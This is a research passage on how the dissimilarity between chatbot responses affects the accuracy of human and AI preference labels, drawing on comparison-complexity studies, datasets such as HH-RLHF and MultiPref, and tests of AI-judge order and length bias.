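In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) argue that dissimilar options can be hard to compare because people struggle to add up advantages and disadvantages, and similar options usually require less adding up. Like He and Natenzon, they assume that the ease of a comparison depends on the value difference divided by a measure of dissimilarity. When options have several features, this measure is the sum of the absolute differences in value on each feature.

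They illustrate tradeoffs with phone plans like these. The last three columns assume a customer who uses 11.35 GB a month.

| Alternative to a plan costing $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per GB | Saving | Dissimilarity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11 a month plus $3.45 per GB | $11.30 | $11.40 | 0.99 |
| $32 a month plus $1.60 per GB | $11.30 | $53.40 | 0.21 |

Both alternatives save the same amount, but the saving is harder to judge at a glance with the $32 plan. The customer must weigh $21.05 in extra fixed fees against a $32.35 saving on data, whereas the $11 plan adds five cents in fixed fees and clearly saves on data.

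Shubatt and Yang tested this with 662 choices between phone plans. Participants chose for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew, and they could earn more by choosing the cheaper plan, so each choice had a correct answer that didn't depend on taste. In the 2025 version of the paper, error rates were about 5% for the highest ratios and more than four times as high for the lowest. At low ratios, participants were also less confident and more likely to change their answers when they saw the same choice again.

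The size of the saving doesn't explain this. Shubatt and Yang designed the experiment to have only two value differences, and controlling for the difference didn't change the relationship between the ratio and errors. They found similar patterns in choices between lotteries and between payments at different times, although there they had to estimate people's preferences to decide what counted as an error.

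Their measure also shows when dissimilarity does no harm. If one option is at least as good on every feature, all the differences point the same way, so the value difference equals the dissimilarity and the ratio is 1. Suppose raters care equally about accuracy and tone, and score three responses against the same reference response:

| Response | Accuracy | Tone | Quality gap | Dissimilarity | Ratio |
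|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −2 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| B | +3 | +2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| C | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

B differs greatly from the reference and is easy to compare with it because B is better in both respects. A differs from the reference as much as B does but involves a tradeoff. C is similar to the reference and as easy to compare with it as B is. A developer who selected pairs by dissimilarity alone would rank A and B equally and put C last.

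Embedding distance has the same limitation, because it has no sign. It can show that two responses differ, but not whether one is better in every way or each has its own strengths. A developer could estimate the quality gap separately and divide it by the distance. *DCRM* (2025) uses a ratio of this kind to assess pairs for training. But this requires a reward model or another judge, which REAL doesn't use.

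Phone plans are also much simpler than chatbot responses. They have up to four numerical features, and the participants knew how the customer used the plan. Raters of chatbot responses have to decide for themselves which features matter, and this could make tradeoffs even harder. But in many distant pairs, one response may be worse in almost every way, and those pairs should be easy to compare.

### Unsure raters and divided populations

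The last premise is that less ambiguous judgments match the majority more often. This is true if everyone shares an underlying preference and goes against it only by mistake. It can be false if people have different tastes, because a rater can be certain and still be in the minority.

He and Natenzon note that researchers interpret ρ in two ways. Those who study consumer demand usually take it as the share of a population that prefers one option, while those in psychology usually take it as the probability that one person chooses that option on a given occasion. The moderate utility model allows both interpretations. A greater distance means that tastes are more divided under the first, and that each person is less sure under the second.

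Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, shows how easily researchers can confuse the two. In an experiment on snacks, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. This violates strong transitivity, and it looks as though KitKat and fruit snacks are hard to compare. But Si found that a population in which nobody ever hesitates would produce the same figures:

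| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit snacks |
| 23% | Fruit snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit snacks | M&M's | KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat | Fruit snacks | M&M's |

Everyone in this population has a clear preference in every comparison, but 39% of labels for KitKat versus fruit snacks would go against the majority, compared with 16% for the two chocolate snacks. The more similar pair has fewer label errors because people who disagree about chocolate and fruit can still agree about which chocolate is better.

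Si developed a statistical test to separate these explanations and applied it to the snack data and to an experiment in which people judged how similar images were. In both, differences between people were enough to explain the violations of strong transitivity, and they explained the data better than difficulty of comparison did.

Difficulty can still matter. If 90% of people firmly prefer A to B and 90% firmly prefer B to C, at least 80% must prefer A to C. If only 60% choose A over C, differences in taste can't be the whole explanation. Differences in taste also can't explain the errors with phone plans, because those choices had correct answers.

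Comparisons of chatbot responses probably involve both individual uncertainty and disagreement between people. Two explanations of a tax rule may be hard for any one person to compare because each is better in some ways. A blunt reply and a gentle one may divide people who are sure of their preference. In both cases, dissimilarity could push p towards one half and increase label errors. More time or clearer instructions might help raters compare the tax explanations, but wouldn't change whether they prefer blunt or gentle replies.

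### When does distance help?

Dissimilarity can affect accuracy in two opposite ways. It tends to increase the quality gap, which makes the better response easier to identify, but it also makes the responses harder to compare at any given gap. The following calculation uses assumed numbers to illustrate how these effects could combine.

Suppose the quality gap between two responses is a·d, where d is their dissimilarity and a is a constant. The rater perceives this gap with some random error, or noise. Part of the noise, such as errors from misreading a response, has a variance of 1 for every pair. The rest comes from the difficulty of weighing differences and has a variance of d². If the two parts are independent, the total variance is 1 + d², so the standard deviation of the noise is √(1 + d²).

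The rater chooses the better response whenever the noise isn't large enough to reverse the perceived gap. If the noise follows a normal distribution, this happens with probability

accuracy = Φ(a·d / √(1 + d²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is an example of the moderate utility model, with √(1 + d²) as the distance. The scale of d is arbitrary, and d = 1 is the point at which both sources of noise are equally large.

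With a = 1, accuracy rises from 67% at d = 0.5 to 76% at d = 1 and 83% at d = 3. It never passes 84%, however different the responses are, because at large distances the noise grows almost as fast as the gap. A higher a raises this limit, to about 98% with a = 2.

The result depends heavily on how the gap grows. The table compares the case above (a = 1) to a gap that grows more slowly and one that doesn't grow at all.

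| Dissimilarity d | Accuracy if the gap is always 1 | Accuracy if the gap is √d | Accuracy if the gap is d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81% | 74% | 67% |
| 1 | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 3 | 62% | 71% | 83% |
| 10 | 54% | 62% | 84% |

Increasing the distance between responses makes labels more accurate only while the gap grows by a larger percentage than the noise. If the gap doesn't depend on distance, the most similar pairs get the most accurate labels, as with the rectangles. If the gap grows with the square root of d, accuracy is highest at d = 1, so a developer should avoid both the most similar and the most dissimilar pairs.

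The calculation also assumes that all pairs at the same distance have the same gap, but some very different responses are equally good. If the gaps at each distance instead follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of d, where the sign shows which response is better, distance still helps, but less. Accuracy is then 63% at d = 0.5, 70% at d = 1 and 74% at d = 3, and it never passes 75%.

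The same formula can describe a population whose members have different tastes. Here a·d is the average quality gap people see between the two responses, √(1 + d²) is the spread of individual gaps around that average, and the result is the share of people who prefer the response that is better on average. When two responses differ more, the average gap may grow, but people may also disagree more about it.

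### What would a developer need to measure?

The most useful measurement is how label accuracy changes with the distance between responses when the quality gap stays the same. A developer could collect many labels for each pair, estimate the gap, and compare pairs that have similar gaps but different distances. The gap shouldn't be estimated by fitting Bradley–Terry to the same labels, because then distance could never appear to matter. To estimate it independently, the developer could have other raters score each response on its own, or use questions whose answers an expert can check.

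The developer also needs to know how fast the gap grows as responses to the same prompt become less similar. Dissimilar pairs are harder to compare at any given gap, so choosing them will probably increase label errors if the gap hardly grows. If it grows quickly, they could get better labels despite this difficulty.

A smaller experiment could copy the design of the rectangle study. The developer would take a good response, make a nearly identical version with one factual error, and find a very different response that separate raters score the same as the version with the error. Raters would compare the good response with each of the other two. They might choose it 85% of the time over the similar response and 67% of the time over the different one, as in the rectangle study. In that case, about 85 labels per pair would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance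 level. The developer would need to repeat this with many prompts to draw a general conclusion.

Showing the same pairs to the same raters again would help separate uncertainty from differences in taste. Having raters score accuracy, clarity and tone separately would show whether distant pairs tend to involve tradeoffs or usually contain one response that is better on all three. Embedding distance doesn't distinguish these two cases.

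## Do people agree more about dissimilar pairs?

A direct test would be to show many people the same response pairs and check whether the majorities are larger for pairs with a larger embedding distance. REAL includes a cheaper version that uses GPT-4 instead of people.

### Relabeling with GPT-4

Zhang and colleagues had already divided the pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset into a similar half and a dissimilar half. They drew 200 random pairs from each half and 200 from the dataset as a whole. They asked GPT-4 which response in each pair was better and counted how often its answer matched the original human label. The test covered the halves produced by each of the three models they were training. GPT-4 matched the human labels most often for dissimilar pairs and least often for similar ones.

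The researchers concluded that similar pairs have more wrong labels. That's plausible, but if GPT-4 reproduces about 65% of labels, a gap of less than nine points between two samples of only 200 could easily be chance.

A mismatch also doesn't show whose label was wrong. Suppose the human labels match the population's majority 70% of the time for both similar and dissimilar pairs, while GPT-4 matches it 70% of the time for similar pairs and 90% for dissimilar ones. If the errors are independent, GPT-4 will agree with 58% of the human labels on similar pairs and 66% on dissimilar pairs, even though the human labels are equally accurate on both. To conclude that people made fewer errors on dissimilar pairs, we have to assume that GPT-4 was about equally reliable on both kinds of pair.

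GPT-4 and the original raters may also share preferences that the wider population lacks. If both favor longer answers, and dissimilar pairs more often combine a long answer with a short one, GPT-4 will reproduce more of the raters' labels in the dissimilar half whether or not most people prefer long answers.

The two halves also contain different prompts, because HH-RLHF has one pair per prompt. Some pairs give raters almost nothing to judge. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), which sampled the same dataset, excluded pairs in which both responses had fewer than three words, such as "Sounds good" and "No problem". If such pairs are more common in one half, they could change its reproduction rate even if similarity has no effect on how people judge.

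### How often do people reproduce the labels?

Human raters often disagree with the HH-RLHF labels too. De Langis and colleagues recruited 300 people to judge ten pairs each, which gave three judgments for each of 1,000 pairs from the "helpful" part of the dataset. The raters' choices matched the original labels 59% of the time, close to the 63% agreement with its annotators that Anthropic reported in 2022.

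If both groups matched the population's majority equally often on every pair, 59% agreement would mean that about 71% of labels match the majority and 29% are errors. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar figure, 30–40%, for incorrect and ambiguous labels in human preference data. A selection rule that reliably found clear pairs could therefore greatly improve this dataset.

Some of the disagreement comes from people who have no preference. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 HH-RLHF pairs, with two students per pair, and let them answer that neither response was better. The students gave that answer 20% of the time. The two students gave the same answer on 59% of pairs and chose opposite responses on only 19%. On the other 22%, one had a preference and the other had none.

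Dsouza and Kovatchev also tested whether people disagree about the same pairs when the labeling format changes. The students compared the two responses in each pair and also rated each response separately from 1 to 5. The pairs with strong disagreement were mostly different in the two formats, and the correlation between the amounts of disagreement was only 0.2. The researchers concluded that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the pair. If so, no method of choosing pairs could reduce it much.

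However, two raters per pair are too few to support such a strong conclusion. Suppose half the pairs have p = 0.9, half have p = 0.6, and the format makes no difference. Two random raters would disagree on 18% of the clear pairs and 48% of the close ones. If new raters judged the same pairs, the correlation between disagreement in the first round and in the second would be only about 0.1, because chance decides most individual disagreements. We should therefore expect a low correlation even when clarity is entirely a property of the pair. The students' correlation may be a little higher because the same people did both tasks, or because the researchers measured the size of each disagreement.

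### Votes on Reddit

The Reddit dataset SHP2 avoids the problem of different prompts, because each post has several responses and Zhang and colleagues could apply all their selection rules to the same posts. It also comes closer to measuring a population's preference, because each response is a comment scored by the votes for and against it, and the comment with the higher score counts as preferred.

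A vote total is much more reliable than one person's label. If 60% of readers prefer one comment, a single random reader will choose the other comment 40% of the time. If 100 random readers vote, the majority will favor the less popular comment only about 2% of the time.

Real votes are an imperfect poll. Readers vote on one comment at a time and may never see the other comment in the pair. A comment that appears early has longer to collect votes. A score of 30 could come from 30 upvotes and no downvotes, or from 130 upvotes and 100 downvotes. The voters are also only those readers of one forum who chose to vote, and they may not resemble the population a developer wants to serve.

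Zhang and colleagues' filter on vote scores also removed most of the close pairs. If each vote were a choice between the two comments, the minimum ratio of 1.5 would correspond to a 60–40 split, so no pair with p between 0.4 and 0.6 would remain.

The Reddit experiment can't show whether individual raters make fewer mistakes on dissimilar pairs. Its labels came from vote totals, which averaged out most personal errors, and the filter removed the pairs where errors would have been most common. If a model trained on dissimilar Reddit pairs turns out better, fewer rater mistakes are probably not the main reason.

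### Distance and rank

There is better evidence that responses that are farther apart also differ more in quality. In three public datasets, the lowest-ranked responses tend to lie farthest from the best one. Two of them, OpenAI's comparisons of summaries and a dataset from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, record which of two responses won. One can use these results to compute an Elo rating for each response, as in chess, and rank the responses to each prompt. The third, Nectar, already includes GPT-4's rankings of seven responses.

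The correlations below are based on how far each lower-ranked response is from the top one, as measured with a small sentence-embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. A positive correlation with rank (where 1 is best) or a negative correlation with rating (where higher is better) means that worse responses tend to be farther from the top one.

| Dataset | Correlation of distance with rank | Correlation of distance with Elo rating |
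|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | 0.78 | −0.53 |
| Reddit explanations | 0.78 | −0.46 |
| Nectar | 0.82 | not available |

These results support the premise that responses farther apart tend to differ more in quality. Distance correlates considerably less with rating than with rank. Based on the squared correlations with rating, distance accounts for about 29% of the variation in ratings for summaries and 21% for the Reddit explanations.

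These results don't measure how often people agree, because the calculation never compares two people's labels for the same pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a larger difference in rating implies a clearer choice between the two responses, but the model leaves out the effect of distance seen in the rectangle experiment.

Every distance in the table is also measured from the best response. A developer who hasn't collected any labels doesn't know which response that is, and the two most dissimilar responses may both be bad. For example, one summary might leave out the main event while another invents an event. They would be very dissimilar, but neither would be much better than the other.

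In Nectar, the distances between responses may partly reflect their sources, which include models as different as GPT-4 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, as well as older datasets. If the weaker models also have a distinctive style, distance will correlate with rank even if style has little to do with quality. A developer who samples all the responses from one model might find a much weaker correlation.

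### Do larger quality gaps bring more agreement?

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement when the systems being compared differed more in quality. The researchers hired five experts, four of them in computer science, to compare long research reports from six AI systems. The experts read three reports on the same question, usually for 45 to 50 minutes, and ranked them, with ties allowed. The researchers split each ranking into three pairwise comparisons, and two experts judged every pair.

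| Systems compared | How often two experts agreed |
|---|---|
| The two best | 55.3% |
| The three best | 57.0% |
| All six | 55.0% |
| One strong, one middling and one weak | 64.1% |
| The best and the worst | 73.1% |

The 18-point difference between the first and last rows fits the idea that people agree more about pairs with large quality gaps, but it probably exaggerates the effect. Hwang and colleagues identified the best and worst systems from the same expert rankings they used to measure agreement. A system can only finish last if experts fairly consistently rank it low, so choosing systems this way built in some extra agreement. The difference could also be due to chance, since each two-system comparison included only about 40 pairs if all systems appeared equally often.

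Pairs with a larger quality gap may also have had less similar text. Judging by its name, the second-best system was a fine-tuned variant of the best one, so their reports may have been similar. The best and worst systems had different goals and designs. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a larger quality gap from the effect of less similar reports.

Agreement can be much higher when one option is obviously better. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people compared image captions, and any two of them agreed 95% of the time on average. The majority also chose the caption with the higher reference rating in every pair. The researchers attribute these results partly to pairs with very different ratings, such as 1 and 4. Most pairs of chatbot responses from the same model won't differ that much.

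People also judge the same pair more consistently when they have a strong preference, although the evidence is limited. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested how people judge responses that draw on personal information. Participants supplied notes about their lives and questions from their ChatGPT history. For each question, a model wrote one response with access to this information and one without it. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

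| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

With so few comparisons, a 15-point difference isn't statistically significant. The result is also about individual consistency, not agreement across a population.

The researchers had an AI model compare 100 pairs per participant and kept the 15 with the most substantial differences that came from personal information. This resembles choosing dissimilar pairs, except that the model judged the content of the differences rather than the distance between embeddings. Even so, participants did not choose the same response again in about a third of cases, though some may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other response.

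Participants were also split on which kind of response they preferred. When the model had ordinary instructions on how to use personal information, participants preferred the personalized response 38.7% of the time and the other one 41.9% of the time, and judged them about the same in the remaining cases. Each participant saw different pairs, so these figures don't give p for any one pair. But they show that two responses can differ substantially without most people preferring either one.

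The same preference strength rating can mean different things. The guidelines in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) told annotators to choose "slightly better" when the difference was minor or a matter of personal preference. The rating could therefore describe a small quality gap or a pair on which people may hold strong and opposite views. The guidelines also told annotators to prefer the shorter response if they considered the two tied in every other way. Two annotators who follow this rule will give the same label to a pair they consider tied, but their agreement isn't evidence of what a population would prefer.

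### How people read similar responses

De Langis and colleagues came closest to testing whether embedding distance affects human judgment. They blurred the text on screen so that participants had to move the mouse over words to read them. This let the researchers record what people read, for how long and in what order.

They suspected that people would re-read similar responses more often, since these might be harder to tell apart. To test this, they measured the cosine similarity of each pair with Sentence-BERT, a model trained to compare sentences. Similarity was not correlated with how often people re-read the responses.

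This is mild evidence against the idea that similar pairs are harder, but re-reading was a poor measure of difficulty. People re-read some part of the text in 54% of trials, most often the response they eventually chose, perhaps to confirm their decision. Re-reading was more common among people who agreed with each other than among those who disagreed.

Going back and forth between the two responses is probably a better sign of indecision. It happened in about 18% of trials, and more often among people who disagreed. Those people also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. The researchers didn't report whether people went back and forth more, or disagreed more, when the pairs were similar.

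People also made many decisions without reading everything. They skipped more words towards the end of a response, and more in the response they rejected than in the one they chose. This could make some dissimilar pairs easy to label, because a rater may recognize a poor response from its opening lines. Raters could also miss the difference between two responses that begin the same way and diverge later. An embedding that averages all the words weights the last paragraph as much as the first, although some raters will never reach it.

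People may not even agree on which pairs are similar. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two responses on a scale that went up to 5 for identical texts. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for meaning. The disagreements about meaning were usually small, with two ratings differing by at most one point 81.5% of the time. Still, if people perceive similarity of meaning differently, no single distance measure can match everyone's perception.

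### Disagreement that distance doesn't remove

Many disagreements arise because the responses are different. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators preferred different responses, and at least one had more than a slight preference, on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

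The opposing views were often strong. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator found the first response significantly better and at least one found the second significantly better.

Three of the researchers then read 50 disputed pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes of disagreement, with more than one allowed per pair. The table lists the most common ones. Its last column is an inference from the examples, because the researchers didn't measure embedding distance.

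| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Likely effect of choosing dissimilar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much detail to give | 38% | 44% | More disagreement |
| How to format the response | 20% | 32% | Little effect, or more disagreement |
| A request with several possible meanings | 20% | 22% | More disagreement |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% | More disagreement |
| Errors that people miss or weigh differently | 14% | 24% | Could go either way |
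| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% | Probably less disagreement |

One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was a 356-word list of factors to consider, and the other was a 53-word answer that it depends on the person's taste. Some people want the list and others want the short answer, and choosing responses that differ more in content won't make them agree.

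In a HelpSteer2 example, a user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request, but the two texts have little in common. A rule that selects the most dissimilar responses will tend to pick pairs like this whenever a request is unclear, because responses that interpret it differently will usually be less similar than responses that interpret it the same way.

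When some responses are refusals, choosing dissimilar pairs could raise or lower agreement. Two polite refusals may be close together in an embedding space, so choosing dissimilar responses would avoid comparing them. But it could pair a refusal with an answer instead, which is another source of disagreement in the study. For example, one user asked what concepts to include in a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response declined, and the other welcomed the question and began to answer it. A cautious rater and a keen game designer could each be certain which response is better and still disagree.

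The researchers estimate that individual preferences, rather than annotator mistakes, influence more than 75% of the disagreements. This estimate relies on their own judgment, and they agreed only moderately on which causes applied to each pair. But if it is roughly right, making responses easier to tell apart addresses only a minority of disagreements.

### A direct test with existing labels

None of these studies measures how agreement within a human population changes with the embedding distance between responses. Researchers could measure it without collecting new labels, because several of the datasets include individual judgments of each pair. They would compute the distance for every pair and compare annotator agreement across distances.

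If researchers split the 1,000 pairs from de Langis and colleagues into a similar and a dissimilar half, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fairly large difference, six percentage points, in how often two raters agree. With MultiPref's 10,000 pairs and four annotators, they could detect a difference of about two points. They would need to compare prompts of the same type and responses of similar length to avoid repeating the main weakness of REAL's relabeling test.

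HelpSteer2 would also let researchers compare pairs with the same quality gap but different distances, because its annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 instead of only picking the better one. For pairs with at least four annotators, researchers could use two annotators' scores to estimate the gap and check how often the others agree on which response is better. If agreement rises with distance only because the gap rises too, a developer would do better to estimate the gap directly.

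## Do AI raters judge dissimilar pairs more reliably?

Developers often have an AI model label response pairs because it costs much less than hiring people. REAL used GPT-4 to check human labels. But AI raters also make errors, some of which depend on how much the two responses differ.

"Reliable" can mean that an AI rater gives a pair the same label every time, that its labels match one person's, or that they match the majority preference in a population, which is the only one of the three that rules out label errors.

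### Comparing two responses or scoring each one

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to get a label from an AI judge. In a direct comparison, the judge reads the prompt and both responses, then picks one or declares a tie. In separate scoring, the judge reads one response at a time and gives it a score, for example from 1 to 10, and the developer subtracts one score from the other. Reward models label pairs the second way.

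In a direct comparison, the order of the responses can affect which one a judge picks. Suppose the judge estimates a quality gap of g in favor of the first response and adds a bonus of b for coming first. It picks the first response if g + b > 0. If the responses are swapped, the gap becomes −g, and the judge picks the new first response if −g + b > 0. Both conditions hold when g is between −b and b. The judge therefore picks whichever response comes first when the estimated gap is smaller than b in either direction, and picks the same response in both orders when the gap is larger.

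Separate scoring avoids this problem, but whole-number scores often tie. If two good answers both get an 8, the developer has to drop the pair or choose the label at random. A reward model's decimal scores rarely tie, but a difference of 0.01 produces the same label as a difference of 3, even though a trivial rewording might reverse the smaller difference.

### The swap test

A developer can detect order effects without human labels by showing the judge each pair in both orders and counting reversals, the pairs where it picks a different response when the order changes. A judge that always picks the response shown first reverses on every pair, and one that guesses at random reverses on half.

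Some reversals are random variation, which a developer can estimate by repeating the comparison without swapping the order. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) tested AI judges of edited images with and without a swap. One judge, qwen3.5, reversed on 60.9% of pairs after a swap but on only 10.5% when the order stayed the same.

In an early test, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced very similar responses, and asked three models to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. When their verdicts were inconsistent, all three models usually favored whichever answer came first.

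Newer judges still have this problem. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 11 judges each compared 500 pairs of research proposals. Ten were consistent on 70.6–92.5% of pairs, and GPT-4o on 45.0%. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tested responses containing advertising, eight judges had an average swap error of 31.4%, and the best judge had 24.4%. These rates don't show which judges are better, because the pairs came from different tasks and may have differed in difficulty.

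### Reversals and the quality gap

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 AI judges on more than 100,000 comparisons. In one benchmark, the judges compared answers from 30 models with those from a fixed opponent, Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were consistent on 82% of pairs, and Claude 3 Haiku on 57%. Judges were most consistent when one model nearly always beat the other and least consistent when the two were evenly matched.

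However, part of this relationship comes from how the researchers measured the gap. They calculated it from the judges' own choices and counted each reversal as half a win for each side. If a judge reverses on 80% of pairs, the win rate must be between 40% and 60%, so the models look evenly matched even if one is much better.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) avoided this problem by measuring the gap with human ratings. The study used 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and 200 student essays that people had scored from 1 to 6. Six AI judges compared each pair in both orders. The table shows how often each judge picked the same text both times, for the quarter of pairs with the smallest gap and the quarter with the largest.

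| Judge | School texts, smallest gap | School texts, largest gap | Essays, smallest gap | Essays, largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 74% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 62% | 84% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% | 65% | 94% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 77% | 94% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 78% | 95% |

Every judge was more consistent when the gap in quality was larger. The essays are the better guide to chatbot responses, because all the students wrote on the same topic. But essays by 200 students probably vary more in quality than several responses from one model.

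The direction of the order effect also changed with the task. When GPT-5.4-mini was inconsistent, it favored the first text 97% of the time with school texts but 3% of the time with essays. A developer therefore can't correct a judge's bias on one task using a measurement from another.

The link between quality differences and reliability may be weaker in other settings. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) compared pairs of scientific papers and found that AI judgments were more consistent when reviewers' scores were further apart, but the effect was small.

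### Reversals and text similarity

A larger quality gap makes AI judges more consistent, but REAL selects pairs that are far apart in embedding space. Zarei, Chang and colleagues tested whether judges reversed their verdicts more often on similar texts when the order was swapped (*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, 2026). Four models summarized 200 science articles from the Guardian, and four AI judges compared the summaries in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, they reversed their verdicts on 24–53% of pairs, depending on the judge and on whether the article came before or after the summaries.

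Pairs with reversals had an average cosine similarity of 0.876, compared with 0.868 for the others. If similarity is roughly normally distributed in both groups, a random pair with a reversal would be more similar than a random pair without one only about 53% of the time, so similarity would predict reversals barely better than chance.

This result may not apply to pairs that differ more. The two summaries in each pair covered the same article at nearly the same length, so almost all the pairs were very similar. A comparison between similarities of 0.876 and 0.868 is weak evidence about pairs with a similarity of 0.5.

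Similarity was more closely related to ties. When judges could answer "Equal", the pairs that three of the four judges called equal in both orders had an average similarity of 0.893, compared with 0.865 for pairs where they picked a winner both times. The fourth judge almost never answered "Equal".

Judges can also become more consistent by declining to choose a winner. Zarei and colleagues had them assess informativeness, consistency, coherence and fluency separately, write an analysis of the summaries before choosing, and allowed them to answer "Equal". Adding the analysis and the "Equal" option reduced order-related disagreements by 44–65%. But the judges picked the same winner in both orders on only 9–29% of comparisons, and most of the rest were ties. Calling ties is a reasonable way to handle close pairs, but it leaves a developer with few preference labels.

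The remaining disagreements were mostly about informativeness. Two summaries of the same length can include different facts, so the judge has to decide which facts matter more. Similar tradeoffs make phone plans hard for people to compare.

### Agreement with people

The swap test doesn't show whether people would agree with the judge's choice. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, used human labels for about 5,200 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on anonymous models' responses. *DSArena* (2026) tested newer judges on 500 comparisons of data analyses. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) comes closest to measuring agreement with a population, because three experts labeled each of its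 100 samples.

| Source | AI rater | Human label | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-4, direct comparison | One person's choice | 66%, or 85% without ties |
| Lee and colleagues | Similarity to an answer by GPT-4o | One recorded preference | About 68% |
| *DSArena* | Three models, including GPT-5.6 Luna | One recorded vote | 66–67% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Average of four scores | One expert's ranking | 51.6% |
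| *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* | GPT-5-Thinking | Majority of three experts | 75.3% |

The 51.6% from Hwang and colleagues is only slightly below the 55.0% rate at which their experts agreed with each other. The 85% from Zheng and colleagues excludes about a third of the comparisons, including those where GPT-4 reversed its choice, so it mostly describes pairs on which GPT-4 gave a clear verdict.

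The 68% figure needs a different caution because it apparently comes from similarity scores, not from an AI judge in the usual sense. For this dataset, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each prompt and scored the other responses by their cosine similarity to its answer. This method can hardly distinguish similar responses. If two responses have an embedding distance of 0.005, their scores can't differ by more than 0.1, whatever GPT-4o's answer is. The two replies that recommend 5 ml and 50 ml of medicine would get almost the same score. Dissimilar responses can get very different scores, but only because one is more similar to GPT-4o's answer.

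Zheng and colleagues also found that GPT-4 agreed with people more often when the two models differed more in quality. Excluding ties, agreement rose from about 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for models with the most unequal win rates.

Some of this increase would occur even if GPT-4 were equally reliable on every pair, as long as people agree more with each other when the gap is larger. An AI that picks the majority's preferred response 80% of the time will agree with a random person 56% of the time if the majority is 60% of people, and 74% of the time if it is 90%. The same would happen with dissimilar pairs if people agreed more about them.

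GPT-4 and human raters can agree nearly 100% of the time only if people are almost unanimous and GPT-4 almost always sides with them. GPT-4 was therefore a reliable rater when one model was far better than the other. But the models being compared ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chatbot, so some of the gaps were very large.

### Stable labels in the wrong direction

A judge may favor long answers, or a particular style, more than people do. In the example with the order bonus b, this preference becomes part of the gap the judge measures. Dissimilar responses probably differ more in length and style, so they are more likely to have a gap larger than b. When the gap is larger than b, the judge picks the same response in both orders, even if most people prefer the other one.

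The following invented numbers show how consistency and accuracy can move in opposite directions, assuming that half the labels are right when the judge's choice depends on the order of the responses.

| | Similar pairs | Dissimilar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picks the same response in both orders | 60% | 95% |
| Those choices that match the majority | 80% | 65% |
| All labels that match the majority | 68% | 64% |

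The swap test would make the dissimilar pairs look much better, although their labels are slightly worse. Asking the judge again wouldn't help, because it would make the same errors.

There is direct evidence that some AI judges prefer longer answers even when the extra text adds no information. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and inserted the reworded list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded answer better 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

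In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary won 74% of the time when lengths varied, although winners were only 13–14 words longer on average. After the researchers made the summaries nearly equal in length, the longer one won 57% of the time. People might also have preferred the longer summaries, which can contain more facts, but the study had no human labels to check this.

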